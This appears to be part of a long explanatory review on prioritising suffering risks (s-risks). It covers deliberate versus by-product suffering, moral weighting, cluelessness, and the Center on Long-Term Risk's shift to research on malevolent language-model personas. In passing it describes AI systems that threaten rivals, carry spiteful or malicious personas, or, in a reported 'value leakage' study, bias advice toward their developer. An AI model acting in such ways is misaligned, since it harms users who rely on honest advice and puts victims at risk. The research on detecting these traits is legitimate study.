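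### The case for deliberate harm

The strongest reason to focus on agential s-risks is that an agent that wants suffering could produce it more efficiently. An employer who runs digital workers uses its computers to get work done, and any suffering they experience is incidental. An agent that wants suffering could use the same computers only to cause it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with the human body, which spends about 20 per cent of its energy on the brain. Only some of that energy supports conscious experience, and only a little of that experience is at peak intensity. If both of these shares were 10 per cent (an invented figure), peak experience would use 0.2 per cent of the body's energy, and a mind that devoted all its energy to such experience would produce 500 times as much with the same energy.

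Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that minds built to feel as much as possible, whether good or bad, would matter more to the value of the future than side effects on minds built for work. This supports a focus on agential s-risks only if enough resources go to producing suffering. Suppose suffering digital workers use 1 per cent of a civilisation's resources, and deliberate torment is 500 times as efficient at producing suffering. Torment would then need only 0.002 per cent of the resources to cause as much suffering. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the actual share to be very small too, and expect far more resources to go to minds built for happiness. Few agents would want suffering for its own sake, and agents have reasons to avoid threats and blackmail, which leave everyone worse off.

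Many agential s-risks would not be efficient in this way. A sadist may want victims he can watch, and voters who want vengeance on criminals would mostly want to punish criminals. Agents that threaten others have a stronger reason to make suffering as intense as possible, because a worse threat puts more pressure on the target. So the argument from efficiency applies best to threats and to near misses like SignFlip, and poorly to popular vengeance.

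DiGiovanni suggests that it might be easier to keep malevolent people from causing s-risks than to influence AI predictably, because we understand how people behave much better. He also thinks that preventing s-risks from AI may require solving only parts of the control problem, such as a system's inclination to destructive conflict. Both arguments are reasons to expect a higher *f* than the one in the table, though nobody has tested them.

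### The case for by-products

Incidental s-risks don't require anyone to have an unusual motive, as factory farming and slavery show. Daniel's view, mentioned earlier, that evil intent makes up only a tiny part of the problem also favours working on incidental s-risks. So does Baumann's judgement that large-scale threats are "very unlikely" to materialise, although he doesn't conclude that people should work only on by-products.

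Baumann's review of present-day suffering also supports this side, though he uses it to check whether one source dominates. He lists the main candidates for the largest source of suffering that people cause today: factory farming, industrial fishing, insect farming and the accidental harm that human activity does to other animals. He isn't sure which is largest, but in all of them the suffering is a by-product. If the future resembles the present in this respect, incidental suffering will be by far the more common kind.

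This argument is weaker if the present is a bad guide to the future, and it may be. Past tyrants could not copy their victims or keep them alive for a million years, so the limited scale of deliberate cruelty so far may reflect a lack of means. Businesses following market incentives have already had the means to cause suffering on an industrial scale. New technology could therefore increase deliberate harm by a larger factor than by-product harm. Precedents are good evidence about motives, but much weaker evidence about how much suffering those motives will cause once the technology has changed.

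Brauner and Grosse-Holz also object that a civilisation could avoid most of the suffering of digital workers while keeping most of their productivity, so a little concern for the workers would prevent much of the suffering. If so, incidental s-risks are less likely than the precedents suggest, which lowers *p*. But it would also raise *f*, because a small effort might be enough to create that concern. The two effects could cancel out, or even make work on incidental s-risks more valuable overall. The work would be less valuable if the concern were going to arise anyway, because the extra effort would then change nothing.

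### The case for spreading effort

Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* accepts for the sake of argument that a small share of outcomes contains most of the suffering, but denies that people should therefore concentrate on a few scenarios. In 2007 the richest 1 per cent of Americans owned 35 per cent of the country's wealth, but there were about three million of them, and they had made their money in many different industries. Word frequencies are even more unequal. In one well-known collection of American English, 0.27 per cent of the different words make up half of the text, but that is still 135 words. Similarly, the worst 1 per cent of futures might include tyrants, threats, near misses and several kinds of exploited software.

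The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that a narrow focus is risky when nobody knows which sources of suffering are worst. People tend to settle on the explanation they find most plausible and ignore the others, so they are likely to be overconfident in their favourite class.

By itself, this uncertainty is a weaker reason to spread effort than it seems. In the worked example, a unit of effort reduces incidental s-risks by an expected 0.001 and agential ones by an expected 0.0005. If those averages already account for our uncertainty, moving a unit from incidental to agential s-risks loses 0.0005 in expectation. Spreading effort lowers the risk of achieving nothing, but it gives up some of the expected benefit.

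Diminishing returns are a better reason to work on both classes. Suppose the first ten units of effort on incidental s-risks each remove 2 per cent of the expected suffering, and each later unit removes only 1 per cent. The eleventh unit would remove 0.0005, the same as the first unit on agential s-risks. From then on it makes sense to work on both. With so few people in the field, many of the easiest opportunities in each class are probably still there, as the Center for Reducing Suffering also suggests.

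Working on several classes can also improve the estimates. A year spent finding out whether painless learning signals require more resources than painful ones might change the estimated probability of the main incidental scenarios by a factor of ten, which would be useful even to people who work on threats. Baumann recommends putting a significant part of resources into worst cases and the rest into other outcomes. This advice applies to the field as a whole. An individual researcher should probably still specialise, since most of these problems take years to learn.

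### How moral views change the ranking

Severity is partly a moral judgement, because people disagree about how to weigh the number of victims against the intensity of what they suffer. Suppose an incidental s-risk affects 10¹⁵ digital workers whose suffering has an intensity of 1, and an agential s-risk affects 10¹² victims at an intensity of 100. (These figures are invented too.) Three ways of counting give different answers:

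| View | Incidental | Agential |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the suffering | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Give extra weight to intense suffering, by squaring the intensity | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |
| Count only suffering at an intensity of 100 or more | 0 | 10¹² |

The incidental s-risk is ten times worse if we simply add up the suffering, but the agential one is ten times worse if we square the intensity first. People who dislike addition usually point to its more extreme results. For example, a commenter on *S-risk FAQ*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a view on which TREE(4) pinpricks (a number too large to write out) would matter more than 7 billion cases of torture. But someone who cares only about intensity would have to say that one more victim suffering just as intensely makes no difference. DiGiovanni reports that, on commonly held views, another miserable life is just as bad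 however many there already are.

The table's last row describes a *lexical* view, on which preventing the worst kinds of suffering takes absolute priority over preventing milder suffering. This view favours work on agential s-risks here only because the example gives every digital worker the same mild suffering. If one worker in a thousand suffered at an intensity of 100, the incidental s-risk would also have 10¹² victims at that intensity, and the two risks would tie. Factory farms and slave plantations have caused some of their victims extreme agony, so people with lexical views shouldn't assume that by-product suffering is mild.

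Views about how much small or simple minds matter can change the ranking even more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of a future in which humans, farmed animals and wild animals spread through space. The future came out good on balance when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but bad when they used the square root of that number. They stress that they have little confidence in the model's assumptions. The result changed because the square root gives creatures with few neurons more weight relative to humans. A creature with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth. If creatures of that size accounted for all the suffering on terraformed planets, switching to the square root would make s-risks from terraforming 1,000 times as important relative to a tyrant's human victims.

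People also disagree about whether happiness can make up for suffering. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread with Baumann on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reply says that suffering-focused effective altruists mostly agree with others about the facts. They accept that there is a small chance of a future full of happiness, and that on many moral views this chance outweighs everything else, but they disagree about whether it should. This disagreement mainly affects how s-risks compare with other causes, such as preventing extinction, but it can also affect how the classes compare with each other. A classical utilitarian may think a future with a thriving population is good on balance even if 1 per cent of minds are in misery as a by-product. That future would then not be among the outcomes that 80,000 Hours counts as worse than extinction, while one in which a victorious AI fills its territory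 with torment would be.

A classical utilitarian would still want to spare the 1 per cent, and could value a way of making their software painless as highly as anyone else. But a classical utilitarian would reject preventing the misery by preventing the whole civilisation, which someone with a strict suffering-focused view might accept.

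## How to choose measures and check that they do not backfire

A measure against an s-risk has to bring about a change that would not have happened without it, and the change has to last. A campaign against digital slavery achieves nothing if people were going to reject it anyway, and achieves little if a later government repeals the laws the campaign won. DiGiovanni takes both conditions from MacAskill's work on influencing the long-term future. A measure that meets both conditions can still do harm by making a different class of s-risk more likely.

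### Targeted and broad measures

*Targeted measures* block a specific pathway to an s-risk. For example, giving an AI system a surrogate goal helps only against threats. *Broad measures* change conditions that many pathways share, such as how much people care about suffering or how well governments cooperate.

Many measures are partly targeted and partly broad. DiGiovanni lists coordination between AI companies as targeted, but it would affect more than one pathway. Companies in a race have little reason to pay for safeguards that matter only in rare worst cases, since these don't improve a system's everyday performance. Coordination would ease the competitive pressure to skip them. It would also make conflict between AI systems less likely, because systems that companies train separately may have incompatible standards for a fair deal.

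A targeted measure's side effects are easier to predict because it changes fewer things, but its benefits depend on one model of the future being right. A broad measure can help even if the s-risk arises in a way nobody foresaw, though its effects are harder to trace.

The choice between a targeted measure and a broad one can be close, as some invented figures show. Suppose a targeted measure cuts the suffering from one pathway by 10 per cent, and that pathway accounts for 5 per cent of all expected suffering. The measure then removes 0.5 per cent of the total, or 0.25 per cent on average if there is only a 50 per cent chance that the pathway works as researchers imagine. A broad measure might cut all expected suffering by 1 per cent, but if there is a 40 per cent chance that it increases suffering by 1 per cent instead, it removes only 0.2 per cent on average.

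DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear which kind of measure this sort of uncertainty favours. He suggests that broad measures suit people who find the specific scenarios too speculative and who think they can limit the risk of backfire in other ways.

Even someone who cares only about the worst futures, believing that they contain most of the expected suffering, may prefer measures that work across many terrible scenarios to measures that target one. Targeting one scenario neglects the terrible scenarios that nobody knows about. Baumann makes this point in a footnote to *Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) and credits it to Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics.

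### Risk factors and unknown s-risks

Nobody can design a targeted measure against a scenario that nobody has imagined. Baumann's answer is to look for *risk factors*, conditions that make many s-risks likelier or worse without being s-risks themselves. He takes the idea from disaster planning. Bad government doesn't cause an earthquake, but it can hamper the response and so increase the damage. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), he describes four:

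- *Advanced technology.* People can cause only a limited amount of suffering without space travel or detailed simulations.
- *Too little prevention.* Powerful people may not know about an s-risk, may not care, or may fear losing a race if they stop to deal with it.
- *Weak security and law enforcement.* Nobody can reliably stop people or AI systems that want to do harm.
- *Polarisation.* Powerful groups have values with little in common and don't understand each other's views.

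Polarisation can affect all three classes of s-risk. Groups that refuse to negotiate can't agree on cheap ways to prevent the suffering of digital workers, which makes incidental s-risks more likely. Agential s-risks also become more likely, because disputes between these groups are more likely to escalate and hatred gives some of them a reason to hurt the others. Natural suffering continues when polarisation prevents a minority that wants to help animals on other planets from trading its support on other issues for a rescue mission. Less polarisation would also help against suffering in an industry that doesn't exist yet, since the people who noticed it would have a better chance of getting others to act.

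Broad progress may be too weak to prevent a particular disaster. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, long before anyone could have foreseen the battery cage, but factory farming still spread there.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that works well in some respects can partly make up for its failures in others. Suppose the risk is 0 with no factors, 1 with one, 3 with two, 8 with three and 20 with all four. Removing one factor then lowers the risk by 12 in a world with all four, but by only 1 in a world with one. If he is right, people should favour measures that would still work in a world where several things have already gone wrong. A treaty that depends on trust between governments might not work in such a world.

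The first factor is the hardest to use. Baumann doesn't consider technology bad in itself, and he argues that the order in which inventions arrive matters less for s-risks than for extinction, because s-risks depend on what happens once civilisation is stable and every possible technology exists. Delaying one dangerous invention would therefore achieve little unless it changed which values had been locked in by then.

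Security is complicated for a different reason. Baumann thinks strong defences may be an even bigger concern for s-risks than weapons that favour the attacker, which military planners often worry about because they tempt each side to strike first. If a tyrant's territory is impossible to invade, nobody can deter him from tormenting the minds inside it. The distances between galaxies might protect him in this way.

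This possibility weakens one of the main arguments for broad work on values. DiGiovanni argues that an s-risk can happen only if those who hold most of the power aren't motivated enough to prevent it. That is true if the majority can enforce its wishes everywhere. But if a small minority has strong defences, a compassionate majority might be unable to stop it from causing an s-risk.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, suggests adding certain ideas to the list of risk factors, such as the view that creating more and more happy lives is worth an increase in extreme suffering, or the belief that humanity has a cosmic purpose to settle the universe. He adds that calling an idea a risk factor doesn't mean that anyone should silence it, or even that it does more harm than good.

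### How a measure against one class can feed another

*AI alignment* is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers want. A system outside human control might run enormous numbers of programs that suffer in order to carry out its plans, or start a destructive conflict with a rival. Alignment would make both less likely and give people more time to think about how to settle space. But DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. An obedient AI would also obey a malevolent user. An AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without doing much about the suffering in it. And bringing an AI's values close to ours could make a near miss more likely.

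The effect on near misses probably depends on how far the research has advanced. When developers have little influence over a system's goals, some progress may turn complete misses into near misses. Once most systems come close to the intended goals, further progress should turn near misses into successes. The same project could therefore increase the risk in one decade and reduce it in the next, and nobody knows which stage the field has reached.

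*Moral circle expansion* means persuading people to care about more kinds of beings. It could reduce both incidental and natural s-risks by countering indifference, but it could also backfire. People who come to value the lives of insects or digital minds may want to create more of them, and some of those lives could be miserable. If developers make an error when training an AI system to care about these beings, the system could harm far more victims than one that had learned to care only about humans. Extortionists can also exploit compassion by threatening the beings people care about, and Baumann says in a note that more compassion might increase agential s-risks.

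Settling space to help animals on other planets creates a similar problem. The ships and industries needed for a rescue would also let settlers exploit digital minds or wage war on a much larger scale.

In all three cases, a narrower measure might keep much of the benefit:

- *Instead of alignment in general,* people can work on how AI systems bargain. DiGiovanni considers this a more robust way to reduce s-risks, and it doesn't require the systems to share human values.
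- *Instead of the value of every sentient life,* campaigners can promote a norm against causing severe suffering. Such a norm gives nobody a reason to create more minds, although it doesn't remove the problem of threats.
- *Instead of space settlement,* they can promote a willingness to help wild animals if settlement happens anyway.

### Adding up the effects

A rough calculation can show whether a side effect matters. Suppose a campaign persuades developers to train AI systems to care about digital minds. In the units of the earlier comparison between classes, it cuts expected by-product suffering from 0.050 to 0.045. It also raises the chance of a near miss with a severity of 20 from 0.10 to 0.13 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

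| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product suffering | 0.050 | 0.045 | −0.005 |
| Near misses | 0.10% × 20 = 0.020 | 0.13% × 20 = 0.026 | +0.006 |
| Total | 0.070 | 0.071 | +0.001 |

The campaign does slight net harm, even though it raises the chance of a near miss by only three in 10,000. If the increase were 2.5 in 10,000, its benefits and harms would be equal. No one can estimate such a small probability that precisely, so the calculation can't determine whether to run the campaign. But it shows that the answer depends on the near misses, and that a version of the campaign that didn't affect how developers train AI systems would avoid this harm.

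Anyone considering a measure can go through the same steps:

1. *Name the condition that the measure removes.* Explain why it would otherwise have persisted, and what will stop it from returning.
2. *Check each of the other classes.* Ask who gains power, whether anyone will create more minds, what an extortionist could threaten, and what an AI system might learn to value.
3. *Estimate the largest benefit and the largest harm.* Work out how big the harm would have to be to cancel the benefit.
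4. *Look for a narrower version.* It may be possible to keep most of the benefit without the side effect.
5. *Predict how other people will respond.* Opponents may start a campaign of their own that undoes the work.

### Can anyone tell whether a measure helps?

The checklist can only catch side effects that somebody thinks of. Critics of long-term planning argue that the unforeseen effects of any action could easily outweigh the foreseen ones, so that we can't say whether the action does more good than harm. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*.

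*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a choice between two charities, an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. One provides malaria nets, and the other grants wishes to critically ill children. In the example, saving a child's life is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. Future generations get 50 if the world's resources last and −100 if they run out.

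If the money pays for a wish, the chance that resources run out is 30 per cent, so the expected total is 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. If it pays for nets, the lives saved might increase the population and use up resources faster. The evidence is consistent with any chance from 30 to 80 per cent that they run out, so the expected total could be anywhere from 15 to −60. Kollin and colleagues think it would be arbitrary to pick one probability from that range, but without one, the expected totals don't rank either charity above the other.

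The same reasoning applies to the campaign to make AI systems care about digital minds. It could raise the chance of a near miss by anything from 1 to 5 in 10,000. At the low end, the campaign would remove a net 0.003 units of suffering, and at the high end it would add 0.005.

One reply to cluelessness is the lock-in argument described earlier, that people need only predict which *persistent state* an action makes more likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* supports the factual part of this reply by arguing that events other than existential catastrophes can also have effects on astronomical timescales, and that values, institutions and the distribution of power might become fixed in the coming century. Another reply, from DiGiovanni's guide, is to leave the decisions to later generations, who will know more, and concentrate on putting them in a good position to act, though that still requires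 knowing what would do so.

*Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Kollin, DiGiovanni and two colleagues, rejects the argument from lock-in as insufficient, because even if we know which lasting states are good, we may not know which of them an action makes more likely. The paper cites examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on dangerous germs could help to prevent a pandemic or help someone to build a biological weapon. Publicity about catastrophic risks could give bad actors ideas. There may also be important possibilities that nobody has thought of, and we have no principled way to assign them a probability.

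Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend a focus on the far future, doubt that any reasonable view of the evidence would put the value of work on AI risk as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. Kollin and colleagues think this is overconfident. Their dispute about how deep the uncertainty goes is over judgements that neither side can test. People who work on s-risks are in a weaker position than Greaves and MacAskill, because a measure to improve the values of a civilisation a thousand years from now may not have any large effect whose direction is clear, whereas a measure that keeps humanity alive has at least one.

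Kollin and colleagues propose *bracketing*, which means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In the charity example, this removes future generations from the comparison, leaving the nets ahead by 10 to 1.

How we decide what to set aside can change which option wins. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Bob or Carl. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever man would get nothing under A. We have no idea which man that is. If we set aside each person whose outcome is unclear, only Ann remains and A wins. Yet in either case, B produces a total of 20 and A only 11. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that uses the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so B wins.

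This version has problems too. It gives no verdict if the largest groups favour different options. It can also rank three options in a circle, so that each is worse than the next. Kollin and colleagues argue that circular rankings are tolerable, and they adapt the theory so that someone who follows it never ends a series of trades with a plainly worse result than they started with.

They conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits. On that view, money that might have gone to research on how AI systems bargain should probably go to something like a campaign for better conditions for farmed animals. This conclusion is about what someone could reasonably do if they have no idea about the long-term effects. It doesn't imply that the research would fail or that the campaign would do more good in total. People who think the evidence favours a long-term measure, even slightly,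 under every reasonable set of probabilities can still choose it.

### When humanity might prevent s-risks as well as cause them

Most of the scenarios so far concern suffering that Earth's civilisation might cause. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*, Vinding and Baumann point out that alien civilisations could cause s-risks too. Humanity could therefore greatly increase total suffering by causing an s-risk, or greatly reduce it by preventing one that aliens would otherwise cause.

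Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units of suffering in space and a 1 per cent chance of preventing 1,000 units that aliens would otherwise cause. Stopping humanity from leaving Earth would avoid 10 expected units of suffering but leave another 10 unprevented, for no net gain. Making humanity more compassionate and careful could lower the first chance and raise the second. Vinding and Baumann tentatively conclude that, on many impartial moral views, it is safest to focus mostly on improving the quality of humanity's future.

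Nobody knows whether the two chances are close to equal, or whether there are any aliens to restrain. A meeting between two civilisations could also lead to a war that itself causes an s-risk. But the argument makes it harder to justify drastic measures against space settlement, since they would remove the possible benefits along with the dangers.

### Suffering, extinction and lost happiness

Measures against other disasters can also affect s-risks. Pettigrew (2022) observes in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that any effort to secure a long and happy future also raises the chance of a long and miserable one, because it may make the future long without making it happy.

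Knutsson asks when it is acceptable to impose such a risk on somebody else. For example, driving a little too fast slightly endangers pedestrians. It seems right to do this to get a badly injured person to hospital and save them from chronic pain, but wrong to do it only to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls something a *pure benefit* if it doesn't reduce anything bad. He finds it especially hard to justify exposing people to extreme suffering without their consent so that others can have a pure benefit.

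Knutsson thinks that settling space to create happy lives would risk severe suffering for individuals who never had a chance of benefiting, because the victims in a terrible future would mostly be different individuals from the happy people in a good one. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction or create happiness should generally be limited to those that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

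This principle seems to count against having children, because any child might suffer terribly and can't consent to being born. Many people will reject that implication. Knutsson goes some way towards accepting it, since he describes not creating beings as an exceptionally effective way to spare them disaster. He also doubts that positive well-being exists, though he says his analysis doesn't depend on this. A classical utilitarian would reply that nobody consents to not being born either, and that happy lives are worth some risk.

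Pettigrew's point also makes the limit hard to apply. A vaccine against a deadly pandemic makes a long future more likely, including a long miserable one. Knutsson doesn't dismiss the pandemic, because he would treat the deaths of billions of people like any other mass death. But someone who follows him would have to weigh those deaths against a small increase in s-risks, and his principle doesn't provide a way to do that.

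His most useful suggestions are measures that avoid the conflict. Preventing a war between great powers would save lives, lower the risk of extinction and remove one of the main risk factors for s-risks. He also suggests helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences, which relieves suffering now and may discourage later aggressors. But stronger defences could also protect a government that mistreats its own people, so donors would have to choose carefully whom to help.

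### Compromise with people who hold other values

Two groups can each choose the measure that looks best to them and still both end up worse off than if they had made a deal. In DiGiovanni's example, one group lobbies against space settlement to prevent incidental s-risks, and another lobbies equally hard for it because they want a great civilisation. Their efforts cancel out, and both groups waste their money. They might instead agree, for instance, that settlement can go ahead under strict rules about creating minds that suffer.

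People worried about s-risks have another reason to prefer a deal. There are so few of them that they would probably lose an open contest over the settlement of space. In a compromise, a small group can still get what it cares about most if the others have to give up little. Baumann thinks that even low levels of concern could prevent a great deal of suffering in a society that takes everyone's values into account, since better technology may make suffering easy to avoid. He compares this to better ways of stunning animals before slaughter. The animals still die, so his example also shows that the results of a compromise can be modest.

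DiGiovanni applies the same reasoning to campaigns for suffering-focused ethics. If supporters simply promote their own view, their opponents may promote theirs in response. He recommends presenting neglected arguments and thought experiments that open-minded people on any side would be glad to consider. He also worries that some converts might try to minimise suffering by any means they think will work, and do great damage by misjudging the consequences.

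Some researchers think the correlated decisions mentioned earlier give another reason to cooperate. If you cooperate with people who reason as you do, your choice is evidence that they are cooperating too. This reason depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, so the lobbying example is a firmer basis for compromise.

A policy of compromise also needs to exclude extortion. Paying settlers to treat digital minds better than they had planned can benefit both sides. But if a group becomes known for paying people not to cause suffering, someone may announce a cruel plan just to collect the money. A useful test before agreeing to a deal is whether the other side would have wanted to carry out its plan if nobody had objected.

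## What research organisations have chosen to work on

The Center on Long-Term Risk publishes its plans and reviews, so outsiders can follow its choices and the reasons it gave. Since 2019 it has worked mainly on agential s-risks, which involve deliberate harm. It has moved from studying threats between AI systems, to measuring traits that make those systems prone to conflict, to preventing malicious characters in language models. It chose to focus on deliberate harm mostly out of concern about suffering, but its reasons for changing topics within that class have had at least as much to do with staff, skills and collaborators.

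### Conflict comes first

The Center on Long-Term Risk started in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, and it spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page. By the end of 2019 it had an agenda on conflict involving advanced AI. Its *Our plans for 2020* quotes the argument for this focus, which is that s-risks might arise "by malevolence, by accident, or in the course of conflict", and that those from conflict are among the most important, tractable and neglected. The argument is also that threats against altruistic values might be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

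The historical evidence for this was the Cold War, which shows that governments will make catastrophic threats. But those were threats to kill people, so they are poor evidence about how often anyone would threaten to create suffering minds. The argument also includes no estimates for malevolence or accidents to compare with conflict.

This list of three sources differs from Baumann's typology. Malevolence and conflict both lead mainly to agential s-risks, and natural s-risks are missing. The main kind of incidental s-risk, suffering that a company knows about and tolerates, has no obvious place either, because it isn't quite an accident. However, the center named the rights and governance of digital minds among the topics it considered very important but had left out because they didn't fit the agenda, along with near misses, sadism and space governance.

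Practical considerations influenced the center's choice of topics from the start. It expected its researchers' ideas and motivation to determine most of what it published and funded, and it called its list of topics a menu. Jesse Clifton, the agenda's main author, was doing a doctorate in statistics. The center had also cut back its public moral advocacy after feedback from other effective altruists, though it said it considered research more pressing anyway. Cutting back advocacy affected the balance between the classes of risk, because persuading people to care about neglected minds is one of the main measures against by-product suffering.

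The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Priority areas* (2020), which the center now marks as archived, lists five areas. Three (multi-agent systems, AI governance and decision theory) mostly concern how powerful AI systems will deal with each other. The other two are malevolent actors and general research on priorities.

Malevolence became a priority after Althaus and Baumann published their essay on it in 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* lists it as the second focus after conflict, although the center was still unsure how the two compared. The center had also briefly looked into grants for moral circle expansion, malevolence, and bargaining between learning systems, but was actively seeking grants to make only in bargaining. It wanted to do more of its own research on malevolence before seeking grants there. It planned to study, among other questions, how an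 AI system could come to prefer suffering, which was close to the centre of its empirical work five years later.

### Money and people

The center budgeted $994,000 for 2020, with the equivalent of 7.4 full-time employees, and $1,830,000 for 2021, with 13.7. Both budgets come to about $134,000 per person, so nearly all the growth came from adding staff. The budget for 2023 was much smaller than the one for 2022 because of a funding shortfall.

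The Center on Long-Term Risk's institutional donors include Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland, according to its *About us* page. The names alone don't show which class of s-risk these donors worry about most, since a donor may trust the center to choose.

Funders don't always judge the Center on Long-Term Risk's priorities independently. In 2020 a new nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, promised to cover roughly its "fair share" of the center's costs. Some of the center's staff were advising that nonprofit at the time, and the center planned to recommend grants to it. This isn't improper in a field with so few experts, but it makes the funding weak evidence that anyone outside the field had checked the center's reasoning.

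### Measuring traits that lead to conflict

In 2024 the center turned to existing AI systems. Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed identifying traits that would make an AI system more likely to start or escalate a conflict, developing tests for them, and finding out what kinds of training produce them. The traits included spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk, and a tendency to make large threats or punish wrongdoers too harshly. In one project, a researcher was training models to behave spitefully in simple games to see whether they would be spiteful elsewhere. The agenda left out tests of dangerous capabilities because other organisations were already developing them.

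The agenda was mainly about suffering that someone creates deliberately during a conflict between AI systems. It has since been superseded, and Taylor had thought it "pretty likely" that the center would change direction within a few years. She was also unsure whether results from current models would apply to much more advanced ones. She put more weight on the researchers learning to define a trait precisely, design a test and run experiments on language models.

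That is a sensible reason when nobody knows which opportunities will appear. But it can't show that conflict was the right subject, because researchers would have gained much the same skills by testing whether models care about animals.

Taylor also explained why technical work of this kind is most useful for systems that don't fully share their operators' aims. A system that does what its operator wants would try to remove its own spite if the operator disliked spite, and an operator who wanted a spiteful system wouldn't install a safeguard against it. Such safeguards would therefore do little against a cruel ruler with an obedient AI, which was one of the center's worries in 2020.

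### The turn to personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* (2025) gave most of its research effort to an "externally legible" agenda, meaning work that AI companies and other safety researchers would recognise as useful. The center reasoned that many promising technical measures against s-risks would have to go through these groups, and it wanted a reputation as a leader in one relevant area. It considered three:

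- how language models develop personas
- how models behave in long interactions with one another
- how AI could help with research on strategy

The center planned to choose among the three areas based on tractability, fit with its team, and opportunities for collaboration. It had already judged all three areas relevant to s-risks, but its criteria did not include which area would prevent the most suffering.

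The center chose to work on personas, which suited its team. One of its researchers, Niels Warncke, was a lead author of the original paper on emergent misalignment, as Taylor (2025) pointed out in *Summer Update 2025*. The work also attracted the attention the center wanted, including follow-up studies by OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Center on Long-Term Risk explained that no specific path to catastrophe stood out as particularly likely, so it wanted research that would be useful in many scenarios. It also widened its concern from suffering caused in conflicts to suffering created for any motive. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) argued in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that studying malicious personas is more relevant to s-risks than other AI safety research agendas, because a malicious AI system could be far worse than an indifferent one.

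They acknowledged that the research could fail. Heavy training might push every capable system towards the same traits, whatever persona it started with. Advanced systems might have characters so alien that human concepts such as sadism don't apply. Personas might also be a poor description of what goes on inside a model. They called the research "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's, but said they didn't know of anything else to study now that was much more likely to carry over. A commenter added that training data contains an enormous number of personas, so researchers need some way of telling which ones matter.

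The center's other current agenda, on safe Pareto improvements, continues the conflict work of 2020. The center chose this one more for the merits of the measure. DiGiovanni favours these improvements over other ways of reducing conflict because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair and, other things being equal, nobody's demands change. An intervention that raised an AI system's demands could make conflict more likely, and one that lowered them could let rivals exploit the system. The Center on Long-Term Risk added that, as it understood, others who had thought a lot about s-risks broadly agreed about the approach, but there are so few such people that their agreement adds little support.

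The center's leadership changed during the same year. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Taylor, who had become research director, left in August for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Warncke then took over the empirical research, and the center did less to build a community around s-risks. It sought $400,000 for 2026 to help hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator.

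### Narrowing to malevolent personas

In the first half of 2026, most of the center's work on personas was about controlling which traits a model generalises from its training. Such control is useful against almost any unwanted trait. One paper it contributed to, on "value leakage", found that a model's values can silently influence its practical advice. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower risk of the AI bubble bursting when a user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. This bias matters for ordinary users, but it has little to do with astronomical suffering.

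In its summer update, the Center on Long-Term Risk announced, without giving reasons, that it would narrow this work to malevolent personas and share an updated agenda soon. The decision fits the argument Warncke and his colleagues had made, and it partly answers the commenter's question about which personas matter. The center is also returning to its 2021 question of how AI systems could come to prefer suffering, which it can now study by experimenting on models.

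The Center on Long-Term Risk's research page doesn't list the updated agenda and still shows Warncke's earlier persona agenda. In August 2026, the center still described its persona work by the same three traits as before. For 2027, it lists DiGiovanni's plans for work on safe Pareto improvements. He expects to keep consulting experts and "wouldn't be surprised" if the priorities changed.

Of the eight fellows who joined the Center on Long-Term Risk for the summer of 2026, six worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on general s-risk strategy. The center calls safe Pareto improvements one of the most robust ways to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, but says a shortage of people is holding the work back. The most likely explanation is that many young researchers can fine-tune a language model, while few know both game theory and the philosophy of rational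 choice. In August 2026 the center ran a four-week online course, partly to find people to hire.

### Who is best placed to do the work?

Lukas Gloor, who had worked at the center, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers might be better placed to reduce s-risks than the people who first took up the subject. Researchers usually start from a problem they understand and look for ways to fix it, whereas the first people to study s-risks started from outcomes that would be terrible by their own values and looked for ways those outcomes could happen. They were strongly motivated, but there was no particular reason to expect them to have the right skills. Gloor added that searching for the worst scenarios makes it easy to overestimate how likely or severe they are.

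Gloor then argued that the most promising direct measures require knowledge of how AI systems work and how developers train them. An agent keeps pursuing its goals as circumstances change, so shaping the goals of early AI systems might have predictable effects even centuries ahead, when events are otherwise very hard to forecast. Alignment researchers know most about those systems, and Gloor asked those who enjoy thinking about the big picture mainly to look out for opportunities. He conceded that it might be too early for specific safeguards, and that a researcher's motivation and other options also matter.

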